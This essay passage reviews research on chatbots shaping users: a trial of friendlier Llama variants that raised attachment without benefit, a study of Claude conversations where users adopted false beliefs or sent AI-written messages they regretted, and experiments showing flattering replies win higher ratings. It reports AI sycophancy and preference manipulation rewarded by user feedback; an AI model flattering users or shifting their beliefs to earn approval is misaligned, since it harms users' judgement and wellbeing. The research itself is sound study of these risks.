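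The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, to make it friendlier or colder. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed personal interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

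At first, people found the friendly versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. They never found the friendly versions more helpful.

Users of the friendly versions, however, became more attached. They felt about 6 points sadder than other users when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But users' sense of connection and of being understood declined, and declined faster with the friendly versions. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

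A company that treated users' desire to return as evidence that its chatbot was good for them would favour the friendly versions. The health measures would not support that conclusion, and users' ratings of how engaging they found the conversations would support it less each week. This resembles a mild version of the heroin model, in which the strength of a person's demand is weak evidence of how well off they are. A lack of benefit does not prove harm, though. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something harmless.

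Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use to train chatbots, overestimate how much people will approve of friendly behaviour in the long run. The most intense friendliness was not the most popular, so a company that trained on first impressions would probably produce a moderately friendly chatbot, and moderate friendliness also produced the most attachment.

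### Regret in real conversations

The people in these studies all knew that researchers were observing them. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and the researchers read summaries that left out identifying details.

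They looked for signs that a conversation had actually led someone astray. In about 0.048% of conversations (roughly 700), a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. Some became convinced that the police or intelligence services were watching them, and ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. In another 0.018% (about 270), users had acted in a way that didn't fit their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and came back to complain, in one case saying "It wasn't me."

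This regret is an independent standard that the other studies mostly lack, because users expressed it themselves without being prompted. But it reveals only some cases. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, so they had nothing to regret. Others may have regretted a message without telling the chatbot. The researchers therefore regard their figures as a lower bound. They looked at each conversation separately and couldn't know what the users would have believed or done without Claude.

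They also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which people handed over decisions or moral judgements to the chatbot, or in which it might have distorted their view of reality, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users had noticed the harm, having acted on the chatbot's words and shown signs of regret, but above average where they had adopted a false belief without noticing the harm.

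A laboratory experiment suggests that this isn't only due to which people rate their conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered hypothetical conflicts and got either flattering or less flattering replies from an AI. Flattery made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use the AI again. A learner that relied on those ratings would be rewarded for replies that shifted people's judgement.

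*Who's in Charge?* also tests whether a company's training would pass on this bias. The researchers took a preference model, the learned reward function that scores a chatbot's answers in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Answers that took over the user's judgement were about as common among the chosen answers as among all the answers. Selecting for high scores therefore did little to encourage or discourage such answers, whereas selecting for raw ratings might have encouraged them.

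### The case that nobody has measured

The real-world evidence comes from different people, systems and years. Nobody has measured every step in a single case where a deployed system changed a person, recorded the change as that person's preference, and then acted on the record. The studies of Claude's users report ratings and regrets, but they don't prove that Claude caused the change or show that a later model treated those users differently because of it. In the trials by Shi and by Kirk, the cause is clear, but the system learned nothing from the people it changed.

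The components of preference overriding already exist outside the laboratory. Williams and colleagues cite companies that repeatedly deploy a chatbot, collect users' reactions and retrain it on them. Recommender systems normally work the same way. Nobody outside the companies can easily see what a system inferred about someone last month and how it used that inference this month, so the missing evidence doesn't show that overriding is rare.

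To study the parts together in one experiment, researchers would need to record, before people use the system, what they want and which ways of being changed they would accept. They would need to randomly assign some people to a version that doesn't learn from their reactions, to separate the learning system's influence from ordinary changes of taste. They would also need to log how the system's estimate of each person's preferences changed and test whether those changes altered its actions. Finally, they would need to stop the system, tell people what had influenced them, and ask the same questions again.

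Most of this is feasible with harmless preferences, such as taste in music, but much harder with the changes that would matter most. Williams and colleagues avoided using real users, partly because repeated rounds of deployment would have been expensive and partly because they had ethical concerns about training a chatbot on people it might learn to harm.
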